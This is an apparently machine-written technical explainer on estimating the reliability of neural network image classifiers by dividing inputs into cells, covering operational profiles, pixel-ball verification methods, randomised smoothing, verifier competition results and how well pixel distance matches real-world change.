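# How to divide a neural network's inputs into cells: pixel distance, latent space or real-world conditions

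## What a cell is and what a reliability estimate asks of it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label, such as "stop sign" or "oil barrel", from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three values for each pixel, or 196,608 in total. Each possible picture is one point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

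Anyone who wants to use a neural network classifier in a vehicle or a hospital needs to know how often it will be wrong. One family of methods divides the possible inputs into cells, estimates how often the classifier fails in each, and weights the results by how often each cell occurs in use. A cell is a set of inputs that the assessor treats as one unit, with one correct answer, one probability of occurring and one failure rate. A partition assigns every input to exactly one cell. Deciding which inputs belong in the same cell is the hard part.

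### Where the probability comes from

It makes sense to speak of a trained classifier's failure probability even though it normally gives the same label every time it receives the same image. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains the usual reasoning in software engineering, which is that nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will arrive. The operational profile describes the second uncertainty as a probability distribution over the inputs the program will receive in use. Two operators can run the same traffic-sign classifier and experience different failure rates because one drives in sunshine and the other in snow.

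Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, state reliability as the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi. This is the chance that the classifier is wrong on the next input in use:

pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x. The integral, taken over all possible inputs, is the share of the profile that falls on inputs the classifier gets wrong.

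The direct way to estimate pmi is to draw inputs from actual use, label them by hand and count the network's errors. This is sound but expensive, because showing with 95% confidence that pmi is below 0.001 requires about 3,000 independent labelled inputs, all classified correctly. Each further tenfold reduction in the target multiplies that number by ten. Neural networks also often change their answer when an image changes very slightly, and a test set with only one version of each image can miss this.

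### From an integral to a sum over cells

Cells offer a way to use evidence about the neighbourhood of each input. Within cell i, the profile density is the probability of the whole cell, Op_i, multiplied by the density of x given that x falls in that cell. Integrating I(x) over the cell therefore gives Op_i times the cell failure rate λ_i, the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input drawn from that cell. Adding up the cells gives

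pmi = Op_1 · λ_1 + Op_2 · λ_2 + … + Op_m · λ_m

Take a classifier that meets only stop signs, in three conditions:

| Cell | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, clear daylight | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Stop sign, rain | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Stop sign, night glare | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.0236 |

The rarest cell accounts for about 85% of the total. A plain average of the three failure rates would give 0.070, three times the correct value. With the same classifier, an operator who meets 69% daylight, 30% rain and 1% night glare has a pmi of 0.0057.

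A fault can also be unimportant because it rarely causes a failure. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Counting faults, or failing cells, without weighting them therefore gives little idea of reliability.

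The sum also applies to inputs other than images. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses it for language-model agents that read chemical hazard statements from web pages. The paper splits the substances into those with one hazard statement, weighted 0.20, and those with several, weighted 0.80. The weakest of the three agents failed on none of 20 runs in the first group and on 30 of 70 in the second, so its overall figure depends heavily on the weights.

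The sum is mathematically exact for every partition, so dividing the same inputs into different cells changes the individual terms but not the total. The choice of cells matters because the terms are unknown, and an assessor has to estimate each cell's probability and failure rate from limited data. A good partition makes those estimates possible and trustworthy.

### Distance between inputs and the gap between classes

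The most obvious way to form cells is to group nearby inputs, which requires a measure of distance. L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single pixel value. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If four pixels each change by 0.1, the L-infinity distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 0.2. If only one pixel changes, by 0.2, both distances are 0.2. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, the radius, of a central input. In two dimensions, an L-infinity ball is a square and an L2 ball is a disc. Squares have the practical advantage of fitting together without gaps.

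All inputs in a cell must have the same correct label, so the cell has to be small compared with the gap between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a data distribution r-separated if inputs with different correct labels are always at least 2r apart. Two inputs in a ball of radius less than r are less than 2r apart, so they must belong to the same class. In the MNIST training set, Yang and colleagues found that the closest two digits of different classes were 0.737 apart in L-infinity distance, which puts r at about 0.37 for those images. They note that the underlying distribution could contain closer pairs than the training set does.

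### The 2021 model and its two-dimensional example

Zhao and colleagues built these ingredients into a reliability assessment model. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller version. Its running example comes from a student competition Siemens organised in 2021. An assessor secretly chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, draws points from the distribution, and colours each point red if it falls in the region and green otherwise. The contestant trains a classifier on the coloured points and must give an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next one. Siemens suggested that a misclassification probability of 0.001 or lower could suffice for safety-related uses, with much lower figures for safety-critical ones.

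The assessment has four steps.

1. Partition the input space. Dong and colleagues estimated r at 0.004013 from the distances between points of different colours. They chose a cell size of 0.004, just below it, and cut the unit square into 250 by 250 cells, or 62,500. They call 0.004 the radius, although it is the side of the square cell, so the cells are on the cautious side.

2. Estimate the probability of each cell. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps together to form an estimated profile. The cell probability is then the estimated density at the cell's centre times its area, 0.000016. This works only if the recorded points represent use. Training sets often do not, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for every class.

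3. Estimate the failure rate of each cell. If a cell contains recorded points, their shared label is taken as the correct answer. If it contains none, the assessor draws random points from the cell, asks the classifier to label them and takes the majority vote as correct. If recorded points of both colours turn up in one cell, its failure rate is set to 1, the most pessimistic value. For the remaining cells the assessor draws random points, spread evenly over the cell, and counts how often the classifier departs from the correct answer.

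4. Multiply and add. The model sums the products and combines the uncertainties of the separate estimates into an upper confidence bound, on the assumption that the estimates are independent of one another.

Dong and colleagues ran the procedure on the Siemens points and on two further synthetic sets, one with relatively sparse training data and one with dense data.

| Data set | Estimated r | Cell size | Cells | Test error | Unweighted mean of cell failure rates | Estimated pmi |
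|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.004013 | 0.004 | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.004392 | 0.004 | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.002001 | 0.002 | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the running example, weighting by the profile raises the figure from 0.0030 to 0.0049, as it should. The classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between red and green, which crosses the middle of the square, where the profile is densest.

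The difference from the test error is harder to accept. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is also an estimate of pmi, and it is nearly four times the model's figure. Dong and colleagues take the low cell failure rates as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change its answer. It is also likely that the method misses some failures. In an empty cell, the classifier's own answers count in the vote on the correct label, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell wins the vote and gets a failure rate of zero. The three data sets fit this explanation, since the test error is almost ten times the estimated pmi where data are sparse and only one and a half times where they are dense. Dong and colleagues concede that the vote is a strong assumption where the classifier has regions of very poor performance, and suggest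 paying people to label those regions.

The upper confidence bound does not show this, because it reflects noise in the estimates and not errors in the labels given to the cells. For the running example, the bound is 0.004899 at the 97.5% level, barely above the estimate and far below the test error. This value matches the published formula only if 0.000004, which is printed as a variance, is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.0088.

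The example also tests the method rather than neural networks. According to the project's code page, *ReAsDL*, the classifiers for the synthetic points were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

### Why two dimensions are easy

A computer can visit all 62,500 cells. The same grid in three dimensions has 15.6 million cells, and for the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit it has about 10 to the power of 1,880. Dividing each pixel's range into two halves, dark and light, still gives about 10 to the power of 236 cells, so any data set would leave almost all of them empty.

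Also, every point in the square has a colour, because the assessor's hidden region determines it, whereas most lists of 784 brightness values look like static and have no correct digit label.

Siemens also simplified the problem by telling contestants to assume that earlier processing had already compressed the sensor data to two relevant numbers. Distance in the square therefore measures difference in the relevant quantities. With photographs, the assessor has to find those quantities, and can look for them in the pixels, a latent space or the real-world conditions.

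The first is the pixels themselves, compared by L-infinity or L2 distance. The second is the latent space of a generative model, a network trained to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images. Each point in the latent space is one of those lists. An encoder maps an image to a point, and a decoder maps a point back to an image. For an underwater robot, Dong and colleagues trained a model whose encoder reduces an image of 196,608 values to eight numbers, from which the decoder produces a slightly blurred version of the image.

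The third is the scene in front of the camera. A semantic factor is a property of the scene that a person can name, such as lighting, distance, pose or weather. Dimming the lamp above a stop sign changes one semantic factor and almost every pixel value, but the sign is still a stop sign. So two pictures can be close in one sense and far apart in another, which never happens in the Siemens square.

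### Five demands on a cell

Dong and colleagues end their discussion of the model with five open questions: how to learn the profile from sparse data, how to find the correct answer for new inputs, how inputs are distributed inside a small region, how to measure rare failures there, and how to choose which regions to test. Each question corresponds to something a cell must provide for the sum to be meaningful.

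1. Every input in the cell has the same correct answer. Without this the assessor cannot generate new inputs in the cell and mark the classifier's answers automatically. The comparison has to be with the correct answer, since a classifier that labels everything "dog" is perfectly consistent and useless. Yang and colleagues call a classifier astute at an input if it gives the correct label throughout the surrounding ball, and some papers therefore call the cell failure rate "unastuteness". Tunctürk and colleagues can do without a shared answer in their groups of chemicals, because they test only substances that have an official record to compare with.

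2. Someone can estimate the cell's probability. This takes enough data from use, and a rule that assigns each new input to a cell without knowing the answer. The chemical study shows how easily the rule goes missing. It groups substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which is part of what the agent is supposed to find out. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that sorting a log of real queries would need a substitute visible in the input, such as molecular size, and they simply declared their weights. Errors here can be costly. In the stop-sign example, moving 0.05 of probability from daylight to night glare raises pmi from 0.0236 to 0.0336.

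3. Someone can check the classifier's behaviour in the cell. The check may be formal verification, a proof that covers every input in a stated set, or it may be repeated sampling. Sampling becomes slow when failures are rare. A failure rate of one in a million takes about a million random draws to show up once, unless the assessor uses a method designed for rare events. In either case the cell needs a description precise enough for a computer to work with.

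4. The variation inside the cell really occurs, in roughly the right proportions. A cell failure rate is an average over the inputs in the cell, and it depends on how often each of them turns up. The 2021 model assumes that they are spread evenly, which is convenient and may be wrong for something like lighting. Zhao now asks for evidence on two points, that the variations preserve the task and that their frequencies match use, and holds that a small pixel distance or closeness in an embedding (a network's internal list of numbers for an input) establishes neither preservation nor equal risk. Zhao also warns against double counting. If the operational sample already contains the variation, the assessor should not add it again as a separate source of failure.

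5. The cells together cover what the classifier meets in use. The share of the operational profile that falls in no checked cell is the uncovered probability, and an assessor who has no other evidence about it must allow for failure on all of it. Suppose the checked cells hold 95% of the profile and contribute 0.001 to pmi. The true figure could then lie anywhere from 0.001 to 0.051. Giving the checked cells more weight does not help, because they contain no observations of the missing inputs.

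These demands conflict. Halving the side of the cells in the unit square makes each cell less likely to contain a mixture of colours, but it quadruples the number of cells and leaves more of them without data. A tiny ball around one photograph has an exact description and very probably a single correct answer, but the only variation in it that a camera would record may be a little noise. The cell "stop signs in rain" contains real variation, and a driver's log could supply its frequency, but nobody can write down which lists of pixel values belong to it. Dong and colleagues call their solutions practical compromises.

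## Defining cells by pixel distance and verifying them

Pixel distance is the simplest basis for cells because it needs no extra model and no description of the scene. An assessor can partition the whole pixel space into a grid of boxes, but there are far too many boxes to check. Another option is to draw a ball around each image in a collection, which gives few enough cells to check but leaves almost all of the space uncovered.

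### Grids and balls

A pixel grid extends the square cells of the Siemens example to images by dividing the range of every pixel value into equal intervals. Each cell combines one interval for each pixel value, so it is an L-infinity ball with a radius of half its side. The grid is a partition because every image falls in exactly one cell, provided a rule assigns each point on a shared boundary to a single cell.

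With a side of 0.2, each pixel has five intervals, so the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit give 5^784 cells, or about 10^548. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. A common radius for these images is 8/255, which allows each value to move up or down by eight of the 255 brightness steps. Each cell is then 16/255 wide, so about 15.9 cells fit along each axis, and the grid has about 10^3694 cells.

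The probabilities of these cells cannot be estimated from any data set. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the L-infinity distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour, and the closest pair was 0.33 apart. Two images in the same box of side 0.2 are at most 0.2 apart, so no two of the 10,000 test images share a cell. Zhao and colleagues propose ranking cells by probability, checking the most probable ones until they hold, say, 99% of the profile, and assuming the worst for the rest. This works only if a manageable number of cells holds most of the profile, and the MNIST measurements provide no evidence of that.

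Most verification work uses balls around collected images instead. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe this as a way to estimate a network's general behavior, and warn that it guarantees nothing about unchecked balls. According to the distances they report, no MNIST test image lies inside the ball of radius 0.1 around any other. If the images the network receives in use resemble the test images, the probability that the next one falls outside all 10,000 balls (the uncovered probability) is close to 1.

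Balls around data are therefore best treated as a random sample of neighbourhoods. If the central images are independent draws from the operational profile, the average failure rate of their balls estimates how often the classifier is wrong on an operational image after a random change no larger than the radius. This is close to pmi only if the change matters little or resembles the variation in use. Zhao and colleagues call such an average over a test set an over-simplified version of their model, because it assumes that the test set matches use.

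### From one box to a proof

Pixel boxes are the easiest cells to verify because a box is a list of independent intervals, one for each pixel value. A computer can propagate those intervals through the network layer by layer.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

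h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

The output is h2 − h1. The network's answer is "A" if the output is positive and "B" if it is negative. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0.5, so the answer is A. The task is to prove that the answer stays A everywhere in a box of radius 0.1, where both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6.

1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2.
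2. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. The output is at least the lowest h2 minus the highest h1, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

The output stays positive, which completes the proof. This method, called interval bound propagation, covers infinitely many inputs with little more computation than running the network twice.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. h1 reaches 0.2 only when x1 is 0.6 and x2 is 0.4, while h2 falls to 0.3 only when both inputs are 0.4. These cannot happen together, and the lowest output in the box is 0.3. The interval method bounds each hidden unit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs, and in a deep network the resulting error grows from layer to layer. At a radius of 0.15, the interval bound for the small network is already −0.1, which is too low to verify the cell.

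Linear bound propagation keeps more of the connection. It bounds each unit by a straight-line function of the inputs instead of by two fixed numbers. At radius 0.15, x1 − x2 runs from −0.3 to 0.3, and over that range the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. Therefore h1 is at most 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.15. The input to h2 is always positive here, so h2 equals x1 + x2 − 0.5 exactly. Subtracting gives

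output ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.65

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.35, where it equals 0.05. That is enough for a proof.

At radius 0.2 the linear bound fails too, with a value of −0.1, because the input to h1 can have either sign. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The natural split here is on the sign of h1's input. If x1 is at most x2, then h1 is 0 and the output is x1 + x2 − 0.5. If x1 is at least x2, the output simplifies to 2·x2 − 0.5. The output is at least 0.1 in both cases, so the whole box is verified.

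| Radius | Interval bound | Linear bound | Bound after one split | True lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No proof exists at radius 0.3, because the input (0.3, 0.2) lies in the box and gives an output of −0.1. An input that breaks the property is called a counterexample, and verifiers usually search for one before attempting a proof.

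A verifier is sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, since a negative bound doesn't show whether the property holds. Branch and bound can be complete, but every ReLU whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of such units. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

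Their verifier can also save time when an assessor has many balls to check. It groups balls on which the network computes in a similar way and verifies each group together from an intermediate layer onwards. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this reduced the average time for a set of balls from 13 hours to 5.

### What a pixel certificate states

A certificate for an L-infinity ball around an image x is a statement that the network gives a specified label to every list of pixel values in which no value differs from the corresponding value in x by more than a specified radius. For a photograph with 3,072 pixel values, even a radius of 1/255, a single brightness step, covers about 10^1466 different images, too many to check them all by sampling.

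A verifier can certify a label that is wrong. For example, it can prove that the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign throughout the ball, in which case the cell's failure rate is 1. If the certified label is correct for the whole ball, the failure rate is exactly zero, however the inputs are distributed inside it. This is an advantage over sampling, which has to assume a distribution, such as the uniform one in the 2021 model.

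The assessor learns much less from a failed check. A counterexample shows that the network errs on at least one input in the ball, but not whether it errs on half of the inputs or on one in a trillion. If the check times out, the assessor doesn't learn whether the ball contains any errors.

The proof also has to cover the whole cell. Zhao and colleagues say that verified regions are normally smaller than the cells in their model, and they suggest setting the failure rate conservatively from the share of the cell that the proof covers. This is sensible in two dimensions, but in 784 dimensions a verified box with sides 99% as long as the cell's fills only about 0.04% of it (0.99 to the power 784). Under the uniform assumption, the assessor would have to allow for failure on the other 99.96%. The assessor should therefore choose the cell to match what the verifier can prove.

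The largest provable radius also differs from image to image. The small network's output at (0.5, 0.5) stays the same up to a radius of 0.25. Bosman, Berger and colleagues study how this critical radius is distributed over many images, which gives an assessor more information than a pass rate at one fixed radius. Complete verification took a lot of computation on some of their networks for CIFAR photographs and German traffic signs, which limited the precision of their distributions.

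Finally, the certificate covers only pixel changes within the radius. No verifier can determine whether a change of weather or camera position stays within that radius.

### L2 balls and the smoothed classifier

An L2 ball is harder to specify for a verifier because the pixels' intervals are no longer independent, so a large change in one pixel leaves less room for changes in the others. In its 2026 review of certified robustness, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* lists Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the current best approaches for these balls.

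*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes how to check that a network's answer stays the same within a given radius of an input x. The check uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. The margin is the score of the winning class minus the score of a competitor, and the Lipschitz constant L is the most the margin can change per unit of L2 distance. If the margin at x is greater than L times the radius for every competitor, the answer cannot change within that radius.

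In the small network, the hidden and output layers each stretch distances by at most √2, so their product gives L = 2. The output at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5, so the certificate holds for every L2 radius below 0.25. The bound happens to be exact here, but in deep networks the product of the layer constants is usually far too high, so researchers design and train networks to keep it low. The check takes milliseconds per input. These methods scaled poorly until recently, but *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to networks with billions of parameters.

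Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It works with any classifier because it uses only its predictions.

1. Choose a noise level σ. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the image, and ask the original classifier for a label.
2. Repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the original classifier gives most often.
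3. Let p be the probability of that label under the noise. If p is greater than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small shift in the input can change the original classifier's answer arbitrarily, but it moves the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so the proportions of the vote cannot change much.

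The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs the original on clean images has no guarantee. To benefit, the operator has to deploy the smoothed version, which needs many runs for each answer, and the assessor has to estimate that version's failure rate too.

The guarantee also has a confidence level, because the assessor estimates p by counting votes and uses a lower confidence bound. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original work used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 photographs. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

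L2 and L-infinity radii are on different scales, which is why L2 radii look large beside L-infinity radii. An L2 ball of radius R contains an L-infinity ball of radius R divided by the square root of the number of input values. On a CIFAR photograph, an L2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.021, or about 5/255.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The best public evidence of what exact methods can verify comes from an annual competition, whose organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of problems) scores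 100.

α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026, scoring 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α refers to adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds to tighten them, and the β to feeding the case splits back into the bounds. It also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6.

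Some benchmarks concern aircraft controllers or power grids, and a few put an image generator in front of the network so that the box covers scene settings instead of pixels. The table gives the winner's results on seven benchmarks whose inputs are pixel values.

| Benchmark | Network | L-infinity radius | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
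| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | not stated | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | not stated | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | not stated | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| YOLO (object detector) | reduced YOLOv2 | not stated | 72 | 66 | 0 | 91.7% |
| Certified training | convolutional networks | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
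| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 1 to 15, apparently out of 255 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |

An instance counts as solved if it yields either a proof or a counterexample, so the share solved does not measure how robust the networks are. On the traffic signs, the winner solved 80% of the instances, all by finding counterexamples.

Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG16 instance, although some of these allow only one pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 values to change. Transformers multiply and normalise quantities that depend on the input, and straight lines bound these operations less tightly than they bound ReLU. For YOLO, at least one predicted box must still identify the object with enough confidence, which is a weaker property than keeping every output the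 same.

The benchmark designers also filtered the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that simple linear bounds could verify and kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% for CIFAR-100. For ViT, they removed both the easy proofs and the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The percentages therefore describe hard cases, and the tools would probably settle a larger share of randomly selected test images. The filtering also makes it easier to see how much branch and bound helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that stops at linear bounds, proved none of the CIFAR-100 instances, while the winner proved 127.

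Filtering also makes false proofs harder to detect. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, compared with the winner's 123. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the filter had removed most of the images that have one. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. An assessor should not take its perfect score as evidence that all 200 balls are safe.

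Unfiltered figures are more useful for a reliability estimate, and the certified-training benchmark includes some. Its designer trained six networks to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. The results for three of the networks were as follows.

| Images and radius | Correct on the test image | Correct and verified in the ball | Timeouts |
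|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Making a network verifiable reduces its accuracy. By comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2021 was correct on 91.5% of test images. Proofs also give a very cautious estimate of the failure rate. For the first network in the table, counting every ball without a proof as a complete failure gives an average failure rate of 0.34, about twice the test error of 0.165. Much of the difference comes from balls in which the network may fail on only a tiny share of the inputs.

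### Larger networks and rounding errors

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) say in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* that exact tools cannot yet handle networks that label every pixel of a street scene or a medical scan. They instead sample inputs from the ball and give each one a score that grows as the network's output moves away from its expected range. They then use one of the highest scores as a limit. With 8,000 samples, for instance, they can be 99.7% confident that at least 99.9% of further samples will score no higher than the second-highest score.

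The method needs no access to the network's structure and works for balls of any norm. The 99.9% applies only to samples drawn in the same way, so the result depends on how the assessor chose to sample the ball. Counterexamples may exist in the remaining 0.1%. This can be acceptable when the aim is to estimate a cell's failure probability, provided the samples are distributed like the inputs the network will receive in use.

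Even an exact proof usually assumes that the network computes with perfect precision. Real hardware rounds after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of operations and the number format. For example, Szász and colleagues note that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. They built networks that use such differences to switch behaviour on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested missed the switch. In the competition, the organisers check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to a decision boundary could give different results in another.

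Murray measured how much rounding error affects Lipschitz certificates. A search on three normally trained image networks found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none for ordinary test images at the usual radii. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which reduced each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered networks, the search refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. An assessor who trusts the source of the weights can therefore treat rounding as a minor concern, but one who receives a network from an outside supplier needs a verifier that allows for it. Murray's verifier does this by bounding the rounding error over the whole ball, and takes only milliseconds per image.

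## Checking whether pixel distance matches real-world change

A pixel certificate covers a precisely defined set of images, but it does not show whether a camera would record any of them. An assessor can check this with a set of photographs before starting verification.

### The distance check

1. Collect pairs of images that show the same scene before and after an ordinary change, such as a passing cloud, a slight movement of the camera or a few minutes' delay. Record what changed in each pair.
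2. Have a person confirm that both images have the same correct label.
3. Crop and scale both images exactly as the network's own software does, because resizing changes the distances.
4. Measure the distance between the two images. For each kind of change, report the share of pairs that lie within the cell radius.

If only two of 100 lighting pairs lie within the radius, a certificate for the ball leaves nearly all lighting variation unchecked.

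You can predict much of the result of this check with arithmetic. The table compares some simple changes to a CIFAR photograph, which has 3,072 values, with the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Change | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance as a multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value brightened by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Vertical black-white edge moved by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 | 32 |
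| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1.7 | 32 |
| Random noise of up to 8/255 on every value | 0.031 | 1.0 | 1 |

A slightly brighter photograph is far outside the L-infinity ball. Moving an edge by one pixel produces the largest possible L-infinity distance, because the pixels along the edge switch from black to white. The brighter photograph is also outside the L2 ball, since the largest radius that randomised smoothing could certify in the earlier example was about 1.9, roughly a third of the L2 distance between that photograph and the original.

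Pixel distance matches noise better, but only if the noise is weak. Suppose a camera photographs a still scene twice, adding independent Gaussian noise to every value each time. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step (1/255), only about one pair of photos in 20,000 differs by more than eight steps in any value. If the standard deviation is two steps, almost every pair does.

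Video is an easy source of pairs. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues assembled 3,139 sets of similar frames, with the frames in each set taken from within about 0.3 seconds of a central frame. Their reviewers discarded about a fifth of the candidate pairs, some for wrong labels and others because the object had moved, the background had changed or the picture had blurred. An assessor who wants to know how a network behaves in use should discard only the frames whose correct label differs from the central frame's, since motion and blur also occur in use.

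### Why a larger ball does not solve the problem

A larger radius can bring ordinary changes inside the ball, but it also adds many other images for which the verifier has to prove the answer. Brightening, for example, moves all the pixel values together, so the brightened versions of one photograph form a line through pixel space. A box that contains this line also contains every image in which the values move separately by up to the same amount, some up and some down.

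*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) tested lightness changes on a small network for CIFAR photographs. When a pixel box enclosed the lightness change, the verifier could certify an average change of only 0.00043, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Making lightness itself the variable and dividing its range into parts raised the certified change to 0.244. The smallest change at which a search found a failure averaged 0.263, so the network did tolerate lightness changes, and the pixel-box method had failed to certify almost all of that tolerance.

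### Images in the ball with a different correct label

A ball can also be too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a change to the input alters the correct answer but the network's answer stays the same. In an ordinary adversarial example, a small change alters only the network's answer.

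A program took MNIST test digits and, for each one, searched the training set for the closest image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the digit to resemble that image as closely as the radius permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

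| L-infinity radius | Method | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 0% |
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

At a radius of 0.4, an editor can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background, which leaves little contrast between the two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that was proven, for 87% of the MNIST test images, to give the original label to every image within 0.4 of the original. On the 100 images altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but for many of the altered images it guarantees the wrong label.

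Training for robustness made this problem worse. On images whose label had changed within a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed with them 0% of the time.

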